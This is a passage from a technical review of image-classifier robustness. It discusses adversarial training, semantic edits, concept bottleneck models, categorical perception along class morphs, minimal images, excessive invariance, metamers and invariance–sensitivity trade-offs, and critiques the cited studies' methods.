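| ResNet50, adversarially trained (limit on total change) | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
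| ResNet50, adversarially trained (limit per pixel) | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Dunn and colleagues call adversarial training counterproductive, but the latest version of their paper limits this claim to coarse changes. The table supports the narrower claim. The adversarially trained networks withstood coarse changes only about a third as large as the ordinary ResNet50 did. They withstood fine changes 14 to 19 times as large as it did, and when all layers could change, they withstood changes more than 8 times as large. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

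The adversarially trained networks are also much less accurate, at 55% to 58% on ImageNet against 76% for the ordinary ResNet50, and less accurate classifiers are often easier to fool. Lower accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, since EfficientNet was 9 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet50 but only slightly more robust to coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail such as texture, and so makes it depend more on coarse features, including misleading ones. However, the averages appear to include every change that produced the wrong label, even where people no longer saw the original class. Some of the large changes that the ordinary networks withstood may therefore have changed the class that people saw.

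### Features that should make no difference

Newer image editors accept instructions in words, such as "make the car green". *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether a network still meets a stated requirement when irrelevant features change. For example, a driving network may be required not to accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The other vehicle's colour shouldn't matter. In general, if the requirement holds for a picture x, it should also hold for the edited picture Δ(x, f), where f is any feature irrelevant to the requirement's condition.

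The method starts with broad features and narrows them down. Mozumder and colleagues applied it to a network that steers and accelerates a simulated car, one that finds cones and pedestrians for a rover, and one that marks big rocks on Mars. The driving network has to ignore irrelevant changes much as an image classifier does, though none of the three is an ordinary image classifier. In the driving test, an editing model changes the vehicle ahead, and a vision-language model describes how the pictures that caused failures differ from their originals. If colour comes up often, the next round changes only colour, and later rounds try particular colours. For each feature, they edited 100 pictures ten times each.

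On average, 93.4% of edited pictures still met the requirement's condition, and failures occurred in 16.3% of tests. A green vehicle ahead made the driving network fail in 39.7% of tests, a blue one in 11.3% and a truck in 10.5%. A dust storm on Mars caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none.

The background had the largest effect. When it changed freely, the driving network failed 90.3% of tests of a rule against steering left out of the leftmost lane. It failed 29.1% of tests of this rule when only the lighting changed, 26.7% when only a traffic-light pole was added, and 51.3% when both changes were made. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes are more harmful, but a green truck caused fewer failures (25.5%) than a green vehicle in general.

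The average of 16.3% is probably too high for irrelevant features in general. Mozumder and colleagues left out several combinations in which the broad feature had caused no failures, including changes of background under four of the driving requirements. Some edits meant to be irrelevant may also matter. For example, the rule about the leftmost lane doesn't apply at intersections, and a new traffic-light pole could make the road look like an intersection.

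### Classifiers that name concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then predicts the class from those estimates. Such a model might ignore irrelevant features more easily. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared one with an ordinary ResNet-50 that shared its pretrained layers.

They made pictures with generators that contain a concept layer, where two numbers represent each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. For a semantic change, they picked concepts at random and swapped each one's two numbers. For what they call a geometric change, they added noise to the latent code, which can affect anything in the picture. Of the two datasets, CUB has 200 bird species and RIVAL-10 has ten very different classes. The table shows how often each model's label changed.

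| Change | CUB, ResNet-50 | CUB, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, ResNet-50 | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise of size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

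The bottleneck model was slightly less stable on birds at every strength. Only the difference at five swapped concepts was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes instead of random ones, the bottleneck model was more robust to changes in the latent code and less robust to changes in the concepts.

The choice of classes mattered much more than the choice of model. Adding five classes similar to the original ten raised the ResNet-50's rate of changed labels to about 12% under noise of size 0.5, while adding five dissimilar classes raised it to only about 1%. With similar classes, the bottleneck model changed labels under noise somewhat less often than the ResNet-50.

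Zhang and colleagues found the same divide in the guarantees they obtained with randomised smoothing. This method takes a vote over many randomly altered versions of an input and calculates how large a change the result is guaranteed to withstand. With the strongest random swapping they tried, the guarantee covered about three swapped concepts on average on RIVAL-10, but practically none on birds.

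These figures are hard to interpret as failures, because Zhang and colleagues had no independent judgement of what the altered pictures showed. They kept only pictures on which both models agreed and used the shared prediction as the reference label. But people use wing colour and bill shape to tell bird species apart, so a picture with one concept swapped may show another species, in which case the label should change. Strong noise in the latent code could also change the species shown. The ten classes of RIVAL-10, by contrast, differ so much that swapping a few attributes rarely turns one into another.

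### Telling the classifier's mistakes from the generator's

Generator errors distort such tests. If the generator changes more than requested, the classifier may react to the extra change and seem less robust than it is. The classifier seems more robust than it is when the generator changes nothing, because its answer stays the same.

Image editors commonly fail to make the requested change, and they also commonly change things they should have left alone. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows one case where an editor left a scene sunny when it should have become cloudy, and another where a change of weather also altered the positions and colours of the vehicles. *DEAL-300K* (2025) attributes such errors partly to leakage in cross-attention, the step that links words in the instruction to regions of the picture. In *SafeFix* (2025),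 an instruction to make someone's hair red turned the background reddish and left the hair as it was.

Automatic checks catch only some faulty edits. In SafeFix, a vision-language model judged over 90% of the edits correct, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) gives reasons to distrust such judgements. It tested editors on 200 pictures per dataset, including birds on land or water and cars in different surroundings. When InstructPix2Pix was asked to change something other than the object, it redrew the object in 75% to 81% of edits, and a vision-language model accepted many of these. With another editor, the model accepted the edits to 92.5% of the bird pictures, but separate detectors found the intended background in only 53% of those.

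Human review is slower but more reliable. In each of Dunn and colleagues' experiments, the five judges saw about 192 unaltered pictures from the generator, and a majority rejected about 53 because they did not show the intended class. Without that check, more than a quarter of the starting pictures would have had doubtful labels. The judges also voted on the altered versions, a step that Zhang and colleagues' design lacks.

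Mozumder and colleagues checked their edits with separate classifiers and looked at some by eye. Of the edited pictures, 6.6% seemed to break the condition. Even if all of these had been counted as failures, roughly 10% of tests would still have revealed a real failure. This check covers only the condition, so the editor could have changed other things too. The driving network was trained on simulator images, so it may also have reacted to the editor's drawing style. Style alone is unlikely to explain why green vehicles caused more than three times as many failures as blue ones, but it could have raised all the failure rates.

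A simple control would be to have the editor redraw each picture without changing the feature. Failures on those pictures come from the redrawing, so only failures beyond that rate are evidence that the classifier handles the feature badly. Checking the edited attribute with a separate detector and comparing the pixels that should have stayed the same would catch most of the remaining errors.

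## Morphs from one class to another, in networks and in people

A morph is a series of images that changes gradually from one class to another, such as from a cat to a dog. The label has to change somewhere along the series, so a test needs a standard for how it should change, rather than counting every change as a failure.

### The ideal response curve

Suppose we plot the probability a classifier gives to "dog" against the position in a morph from cat to dog. If the classifier should report the mixture, the ideal curve is a straight line, with a probability of 0.3 for a picture that is 30% dog. If it should name the animal, the curve should stay near 0 while the picture looks like a cat, rise steeply where the animal is hard to identify, then stay near 1.

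Ordinary training favours the flat, steep, flat curve. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label, averaged over the training pictures. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains that this average is lowest when the output for each picture equals the true probability of each class given that picture. Far more than 70% of the photographs that look 70% like a cat and 30% like a dog show cats, so the best output for them gives "cat" a probability far above 70%.

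Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, use a toy example that makes this concrete. A single feature x describes each animal. In each of two classes, which we can call cats and dogs, x follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.25, centred on −0.5 for cats and 0.5 for dogs. If both animals are equally common, then

P(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x))

The 4 is the distance between the two centres divided by the variance. From the typical cat to the typical dog, the probability rises gently from 0.12 to 0.88. The ideal answer switches more abruptly when a feature separates the classes better. With a variance of 0.05, for example, the 4 becomes 20, and the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within the middle 22% of the path.

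This argument determines the curve only where there are training pictures. Hardly any photographs show an animal halfway between a cat and a dog, so training leaves open exactly where a network switches on a morph and how steeply. (Mixup, which trains networks on blended pictures with blended labels, is an exception.)

An abrupt switch is therefore not a fault in itself. A more informative test is whether the label switches only once, and whether it does so where people would switch. Suppose four pictures change gradually from a cat to a dog. If the classifier's probabilities for "dog" are 0.01, 0.03, 0.96 and 0.99, the largest jump is 0.93, but we would expect this from a sensible classifier. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.99, the largest jump is smaller, at 0.79, but the label changes from cat to dog, back to cat, and to dog again.

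### Categorical perception in people

People's answers also follow a flat, steep, flat curve, which psychologists call categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trace the idea to a 1957 experiment in which Liberman and colleagues synthesised a series of syllables from "ba" to "da" by changing one acoustic property in equal steps. Listeners' labels changed within a narrow part of the series. Listeners were also better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba" that differed physically by the same amount. Speakers of other languages show the same effect at the boundaries between their own speech sounds, which suggests that learning is involved.

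Beale and Keil found the same pattern in 1995 with morphs between familiar faces, such as Kennedy's and Clinton's. Viewers found neighbouring pictures easiest to tell apart near the point where they began to identify the face as the other person.

A peak in discrimination could arise simply because listeners silently name each sound and notice a difference only when the names differ, so the definition in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) requires the peak to be higher than the labels alone would predict. In experiments, listeners could always tell apart sounds with the same name better than an early theory allowed. That theory held that people rely on names alone, which would make such sounds practically indistinguishable. Learning the categories must therefore affect perception before the listener chooses a name.

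### Why learning should stretch the boundary region

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the effect by asking how noisy neurons should encode a stimulus x if the only goal is to identify its class. They compare two kinds of sensitivity. F_cat(x) measures how strongly the class probabilities change when x changes slightly, and F_code(x) measures how strongly the neural activity changes. With many neurons, the best code is the one that minimises

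cost = ½ × average over x of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

In the toy example with a variance of 0.25, F_cat is 4 at the boundary and about 0.28 at x = 1, well inside the dog class. If F_code is 2 at both points, the boundary contributes 1 to the cost and the other point contributes 0.07. Doubling the neurons' sensitivity would reduce the cost by 0.5 at the boundary but only 0.035 at x = 1, so extra sensitivity helps most near the boundary. Equal steps in x should therefore produce larger changes in activity there, as if learning had stretched the representation. An ideal observer's ability to tell two neighbouring stimuli apart grows with the square root of F_code, so it also peaks near the boundary, even if the observer never compares the stimuli's names.

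The 2025 paper extends the theory to artificial networks with many layers. It also shows that F_cat peaks exactly on the boundary if both classes vary equally, and otherwise typically a short distance from it. The theory describes ideal learning from the whole distribution of possible images in very wide networks, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary trained networks come close to this ideal.

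### Making the pictures in between

Such experiments need believable pictures between the two classes. The simplest method is to blend the pixels of two photographs, but halfway between a cat and a dog this gives a double exposure rather than an animal that could be either. Random changes to pixels don't help, since they almost never alter what a picture shows. In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018) therefore changed the latent code of an image generator, where even random steps produce different but recognisable content.

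An autoencoder can also make morphs. One half of this network compresses a picture into a short code, and the other half reconstructs the picture from the code. Mixing the codes of a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 and decoding the result gives a shape that still looks like a digit.

Diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, can work from a mixture of two descriptions. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, represented the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and combined them:

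mixture = (1 − α) × embedding of "a duck" + α × embedding of "a rabbit"

| Method | What changes in equal steps | What stays roughly constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel blending | Pixel values | The layout of both originals | Middle pictures are double exposures |
| Autoencoder | The code of two real pictures | The look of the training pictures | The path can cross a third class |
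| Generative adversarial network | The generator's input | The realism of the picture | Irrelevant details change too |
| Diffusion model with mixed prompts | The share of each prompt | The strength of the text's influence | Different random starts give different pictures |

None of these methods guarantees that equal steps look equal to people. Peterson and colleagues provide some evidence that a generator's code matches human categories only loosely. They had people repeatedly choose which of two generated pictures better showed a category such as "bird", and used the choices to map where that category lies in the code. These maps classified 35% to 42% of real photographs correctly, depending on the method and the categories, compared with 20% by chance. The middle of the code is therefore not necessarily the right place for a switch from one class to another.

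### Digits, cats and dogs

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured the stretching layer by layer. For two neighbouring pictures in a morph, they took the lists of activations f(x₁) and f(x₂) and calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ × ‖f(x₂)‖)

It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Before training, the distance between neighbours was nearly constant along a morph from 4 to 9. After the network had learned to recognise digits, the distance peaked where the label switched, more sharply in the second hidden layer than in the first. The peak also grew sharper with depth in an average over 1650 digit morphs in a network with three hidden layers.

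These morphs provide little evidence about whether networks switch only once. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal started with 4500 pairs of digits and kept only morphs on which the two end classes together always had a probability above 0.95, with the boundary well away from both ends. This excluded morphs that passed through a third digit. The selection makes sense for studying the boundary, but it also removes some of the cases where a network might switch more than once.

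The cat and dog experiment included a control for changes within a class. A generative adversarial network produced a loop of 28 pictures that led from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog, and back to the first dog. If training stretches only the boundaries, the distance between neighbouring pictures should peak in the two transitions between species and not in the other two. This happened in the last hidden layer, where neighbouring pictures differed noticeably only if they lay on opposite sides of the boundary. The first convolutional layers had no such peak. They responded most when a tongue appeared, which changes the pixels a lot but is irrelevant to the species. The last convolutional layers were in between, with visible differences within each species but a clear peak at the boundary.

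A morph tests only one path through the images, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also calculated a categoricality index for each layer. The index measures how well the distances between pairs of pictures from the same class separate from the distances between pairs from different classes. It is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these two sets of distances, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For example, if 90% of same-class pairs but only 20% of different-class pairs are closer than some distance, the gap there is 0.7. The index is 1 if the two sets don't overlap.

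In an untrained VGG16, the index was the same at every depth. In one trained on ImageNet, the first layers hardly differed from the untrained ones, the later convolutional layers were clearly more categorical, and the last two dense layers were the most categorical. On digits, the index also rose with depth without dropout, a training method that adds noise to the layers, so the noise did not cause the rise. The brain seems to have a similar gradient. In monkeys that sorted pictures into categories, Freedman and colleagues found stronger category effects in neurons of the prefrontal cortex than in those of an earlier visual area.

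### People and networks on the same morphs

Hu and colleagues showed 300 duck–rabbit pictures to 19 people and eight ImageNet classifiers. The share of "rabbit" in the prompt, α, ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. People saw each picture for half a second and chose between the two animals. For the classifiers, Hu and colleagues compared the average probability of ImageNet's three rabbit and hare classes with that of its two duck classes. They then simulated 19 "participants", each answering at random according to these probabilities.

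They fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of answers. The boundary is the value of α at which "rabbit" and "duck" are equally likely, and the slope is the curve's steepness there. The table gives the boundary at three guidance scales and the slope at the middle one.

| Observer | Boundary, guidance 2.5 | Boundary, guidance 7.5 | Boundary, guidance 15 | Slope, guidance 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.494 | 0.480 | 0.485 | 6.4 |
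| ViT-B/16 | 0.427 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.436 | 7.9 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.430 | 7.2 |
| AlexNet | 0.362 | 0.418 | 0.464 | 7.2 |

At every guidance scale, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower share of rabbit than people did. At a guidance scale of 7.5, people would usually see a mixture with 45% rabbit as a duck, while ResNet-50 would usually classify it as a rabbit. Transformers and convolutional networks had similar boundaries, and CORnet-S, whose design follows the brain's visual system, was no closer to people than the others. In a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, the classifiers were again more biased than people, though the difference was smaller.

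The list of classes may explain part of the difference. ImageNet's duck classes are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so for a picture of some other duck, the classifier may assign most of the probability to classes that the comparison ignores. "Rabbit" would then overtake "duck" too early in the morph, even if the classifier detected a duck-like bird.

The classifiers' curves were also mostly steeper, but this is weaker evidence. Like the mean absolute change, the slope depends on the networks' overall confidence. Many of the published slopes also lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals, including people's slope at a guidance scale of 7.5, which suggests a problem in the calculation. The curves also combine ten different pictures for each setting, so they can't show whether a classifier goes back and forth on a single morph.

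Another approach is to generate pictures on a network's boundary and see whether people also find them ambiguous. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to make handwritten digits that either left a classifier undecided between two numbers or made two classifiers disagree. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who disagreed noticeably about more than half of the pictures.

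However, the network's uncertainty did not predict people's uncertainty well. For one VGG network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. The low initial correlation may partly reflect the choice of pictures, since a network's uncertainty varies little when it is undecided about nearly all of them, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, the improvement shows that a standard architecture can learn which digits people find ambiguous.

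In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same with 1678 generated faces and 66 people. For nearly 80% of the faces, at least 60% of answers named one of the two intended emotions. This figure includes faces for which people largely agreed on one emotion, so it overstates how often people and networks were undecided about the same face.

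### Small changes that make people switch

People can also stop recognising an object after a small change. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest crops of photographs that people still recognise. If at least half of the participants recognised a crop, they tested slightly smaller crops from within it. They stopped when participants recognised a crop but none of the smaller ones within it. Such a crop, sometimes only 10 by 10 pixels, is called a minimal image.

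Ullman and colleagues searched for crops at which people's recognition collapsed, and then tested computer models on those same crops. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the average drop in recognition from a minimal image to a smaller crop as 71 percentage points for people and 14 for the models. When Funke and colleagues repeated the comparison under more equal conditions, the difference disappeared.

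In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) searched for the crops at which networks fail. They tested every square crop of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, then moved each crop by one pixel or shrank its sides by two pixels. For almost 8% of crops a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, at least one such shrinking changed a ResNet's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For crops four-fifths as wide, the figure was almost 2%.

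Sensitivity to position does not fully explain these failures. On CIFAR-10, Srivastava and colleagues made a network almost insensitive to position by pooling over the whole feature map. This reduced the share of one-pixel shifts that changed the label from 75% to 10% when a 12-pixel picture moved on a black canvas. But the label still changed for about 65% of 12-pixel crops when the crop moved, because a moving crop loses some pixels and gains others.

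The changes that made the networks fail had much less effect on people. Across 40 pairs of crops, the networks' confidence in the correct class differed between the two crops by 56 points on average, while people's recognition rates differed by 14.5. This comparison has the opposite bias to Ullman and colleagues', because the search selected crops on which networks fail. People also had only ten broad labels to choose from. Together, the two studies are better evidence that people and networks fail in different places than that either is more fragile. In six photographs that Srivastava and colleagues tested on both, the locations of people's and networks' minimal images overlapped by less than 6%. People's minimal images lay on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' often contained mostly background.

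Small computed changes to a whole picture can also alter what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50s to compute changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine names. The largest changes had a Euclidean length of 30, or about 20 of 255 brightness steps per pixel value. This is about 12 times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet, but well below the usual distance between two photographs.

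Changes computed with an ordinary network had little effect on people. When the changes were computed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues designed the changes to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, had no effect. Letting people look at the picture for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

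These answers are not necessarily mistakes, because the computed changes add recognisable features of the target animal. A picture of a dog altered to look like a cat has arguably changed in meaning. People needed changes about twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did for the same share of their answers to change.

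## When the meaning changes and the answer does not

A network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly consistent, so high consistency is desirable only if the answer also changes when the image comes to show something else. On most morphs it does, but those follow a path that an image generator happened to produce. Other researchers have searched for changes to an image that alter its meaning but do not change the network's answer, and have found them almost everywhere they looked.

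Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define the problem in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by comparing a classifier c with an oracle o, which always gives the true label. In practice, the oracle is a person. For a picture x and a changed version x′, there are two ways to fail:

too sensitive: c(x′) ≠ c(x), although o(x′) = o(x)

excessively invariant: c(x′) = c(x), although o(x′) ≠ o(x)

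Under one-pixel shifts, the networks' answers changed although the meaning did not. Excessive invariance is the reverse, but a single picture can show both failures. Suppose a picture looks like a dog and a network labels it "goose". The picture differs only slightly from an ordinary photograph of the same dog but gets a different label, and it gets the same label as a photograph of a goose despite looking completely different. Every misclassified picture is an example of excessive invariance in this weak sense, so an experiment has to show something more, such as identical logits or unbroken confidence along the path between the two images.

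### New picture, same logits

A thousand logits cannot hold all the information in a photograph, so many different pictures must produce the same logits. To find out what such pictures look like, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose output has as many numbers as its input and can be converted back into that input exactly. The first 1000 output numbers are the logits for ImageNet's classes, and the rest are not used for classification. The network mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures, about the same as a VGG19 or a ResNet-18.

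They then took the logits of one picture A and the ignored numbers of another picture B, and ran the network backwards:

x′ = F⁻¹(logits of A, ignored numbers of B)

The resulting picture looks like B, but the classifier gives it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1000 classes. This worked for almost any pair of images. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the effect does not depend on the invertible design.

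A toy problem helps explain how an accurate network can have this weakness. Each example is a point in 100 dimensions that lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. Jacobsen and colleagues' network classified every point correctly, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. In earlier work on this problem, Gilmer and colleagues had found networks that ignored up to 60% of the coordinates and were still almost perfectly accurate. The squares of all 100 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 100 on the outer. For a random point, the squares of any 40 coordinates add up to roughly 0.4 on the inner sphere and 40 on the outer, which is enough to separate the classes. A network that uses only those 40 will give the same answer if the other 60 are enlarged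 until a point on the inner sphere reaches the outer one.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards logits that predict the label but gives the network no reason to use further evidence once they do. To address this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make this impossible. After this training, swapping the ignored numbers between two images of handwritten digits changed the style of the digits but no longer changed which digits they were.

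They also planted a single pixel in each training picture whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was missing at test time, the invertible network had an error rate of 57% with ordinary training and 35% with the remedy. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 points is larger because it is measured against a ResNet, a different architecture.

### Confidence all the way from goose to dog

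Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for continuous paths between pictures of different classes. Their algorithm starts at, say, a photograph of a goose and heads for one of a Scottish terrier. At each point, let d be the remaining difference from the target and g the direction in which the network's error on "goose" rises fastest. The next step is

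step = η × (d − the part of d that lies along g)

where η sets the step size. Leaving out the part along g keeps the confidence in "goose" roughly constant, and a small extra correction makes up for any loss. The search stops if confidence falls too far.

Even with this restriction, the path can end close to the terrier, because a picture of 150,528 numbers can change in that many independent directions and the rule blocks only one of them at a time. In a linear classifier, if the two photographs are 100 units apart and their difference has a component of 1 unit along g, the path can end 1 unit from the terrier.

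Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets. They also measured confidence along the straight line from each original to the end of its path, and across the triangle of blends between the original and two end pictures. The last column gives the typical difference between the end picture and its target, in brightness steps out of 255.

| Network | Confidence, original | Confidence, straight line | Confidence, triangle | Difference from target |
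|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 7 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 3 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 12 |

The new finding of Balasubramanian and colleagues is that the ResNet-50 stays confident along the whole straight line from the goose to their terrier. On its own, the terrier, which differs from the original photograph by two brightness steps and gets the label "goose", is an ordinary adversarial example. But when they blended the goose with adversarial terriers made in the usual way, the network's confidence dropped to almost zero in between. Their own end pictures avoided this drop for arbitrary pairs of classes. High confidence is appropriate for the first part of such a line, where the picture still mostly shows a goose, but hardly for the last.

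They conclude that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. The triangle supports this for the ResNet-50 but not for DeiT-S, a small transformer. For DeiT-S, average confidence in the triangle fell, and the end pictures kept visible traces of the original.

### Metamers

Two lights with different wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, and vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They fed a network a natural photograph and recorded its representation at one layer. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until it produced nearly the same representation. They kept a result only if the network gave both pictures the same label and their representations matched far more closely,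 on three different measures, than those of random photographs.

If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object in its metamers. Participants chose between 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. They recognised metamers from the early layers of ten networks well, including five trained on larger datasets, but accuracy fell with depth and came close to chance at the last layers. Many of the late metamers look like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise, so training with labels is not the cause.

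Other networks mostly failed on a standard ResNet-50's late metamers too. In general, other networks recognised the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues infer that much of the invariance is specific to each network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) offers some support, because matching several models at once made metamers easier to recognise, though this failed for groups of transformers.

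An AlexNet with anti-aliasing filters before its subsampling steps had much more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers than a version with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, although both resisted adversarial changes equally well. The filters brought little improvement at the final layers.

The test can only rule a network out. A network that copied its input would pass, since its only metamer would be the original photograph.

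### Texture without shape

One thing that people rely on and networks may neglect is overall shape. Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that a network can classify ImageNet photographs quite well by adding up evidence from small patches, with no regard to where in the picture the patches lie. For such a network, a cat whose ears, eyes and fur have changed places is as good as an intact one. Geirhos and colleagues tested the same preference in ordinary networks with pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape and the networks mostly named the texture. (Wu and colleagues' shuffled blocks rest on the same idea.)

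Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by giving each digit class its own background texture during training and reassigning the textures at random for the test. A ResNet that had made no errors in training got 88% of the test digits wrong, when guessing would get 90% wrong. It had learned the texture and almost nothing about the digit. Their remedy reduced the invertible network's errors only from 74% to 60%.

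Texture can't be the whole explanation, however. Geirhos and colleagues had made networks rely more on shape by training them on restyled photographs, in which texture no longer indicates the class. Feather and colleagues generated metamers from two networks trained this way, and people found them just as hard to recognise as metamers from standard networks.

### When the required stability is too large

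The changes discussed so far were large when measured in pixels, but small changes can also alter an image's meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for stability is harmful in such cases. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist small pixel changes were more prone than undefended ones to keep the same answer when the meaning changed.

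Closing the left side of a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the closing strokes have brightness t, from 0 to 1, and people read an 8 once t exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that the classifier must give the same answer whenever t changes by up to 0.3.

| Digit | Stroke brightness t | Answer must stay the same up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No conflict with people |
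| Smudged 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Digits between 0.5 and 0.6 are 8s to people, but must get the label 3 |

A radius of 0.1 would suit the smudged 3, but it would allow the classifier to misclassify the clean one after a harmless change of 0.2, so no single radius is right for both. If the training data also contained an 8 with t = 0.6, the requirement would contradict itself, because that digit would have to remain an 8 down to 0.3. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains few such borderline cases, so training can succeed without anyone noticing the problem.

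A better measure of distance would solve this, one that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly, because it would let us label any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

To test real networks, they searched for the nearest training digit of another class to each of 100 MNIST digits, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered each digit towards its neighbour, either by changing few pixels or by changing any pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Forty people labelled the results, and a digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often a network also gave the relabelled digits their new label.

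| Change | Digits people relabelled | Undefended network agrees | Network built to resist such changes agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55 of 100 | 80% | 38% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21 of 100 | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37 of 100 | 51% | 8% |

The 0.3 row is based on only 21 digits, and even the undefended network missed most of them. But the direction is the same in every row. In a separate series of networks, training against larger changes also steadily lowered agreement with people.

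One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that it labels 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label, which people no longer consider correct for many of these digits.

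Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a network's good performance on ordinary test digits to features that happen to predict the class in a tidy dataset and that small changes hardly affect. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data made such clues less useful and raised agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

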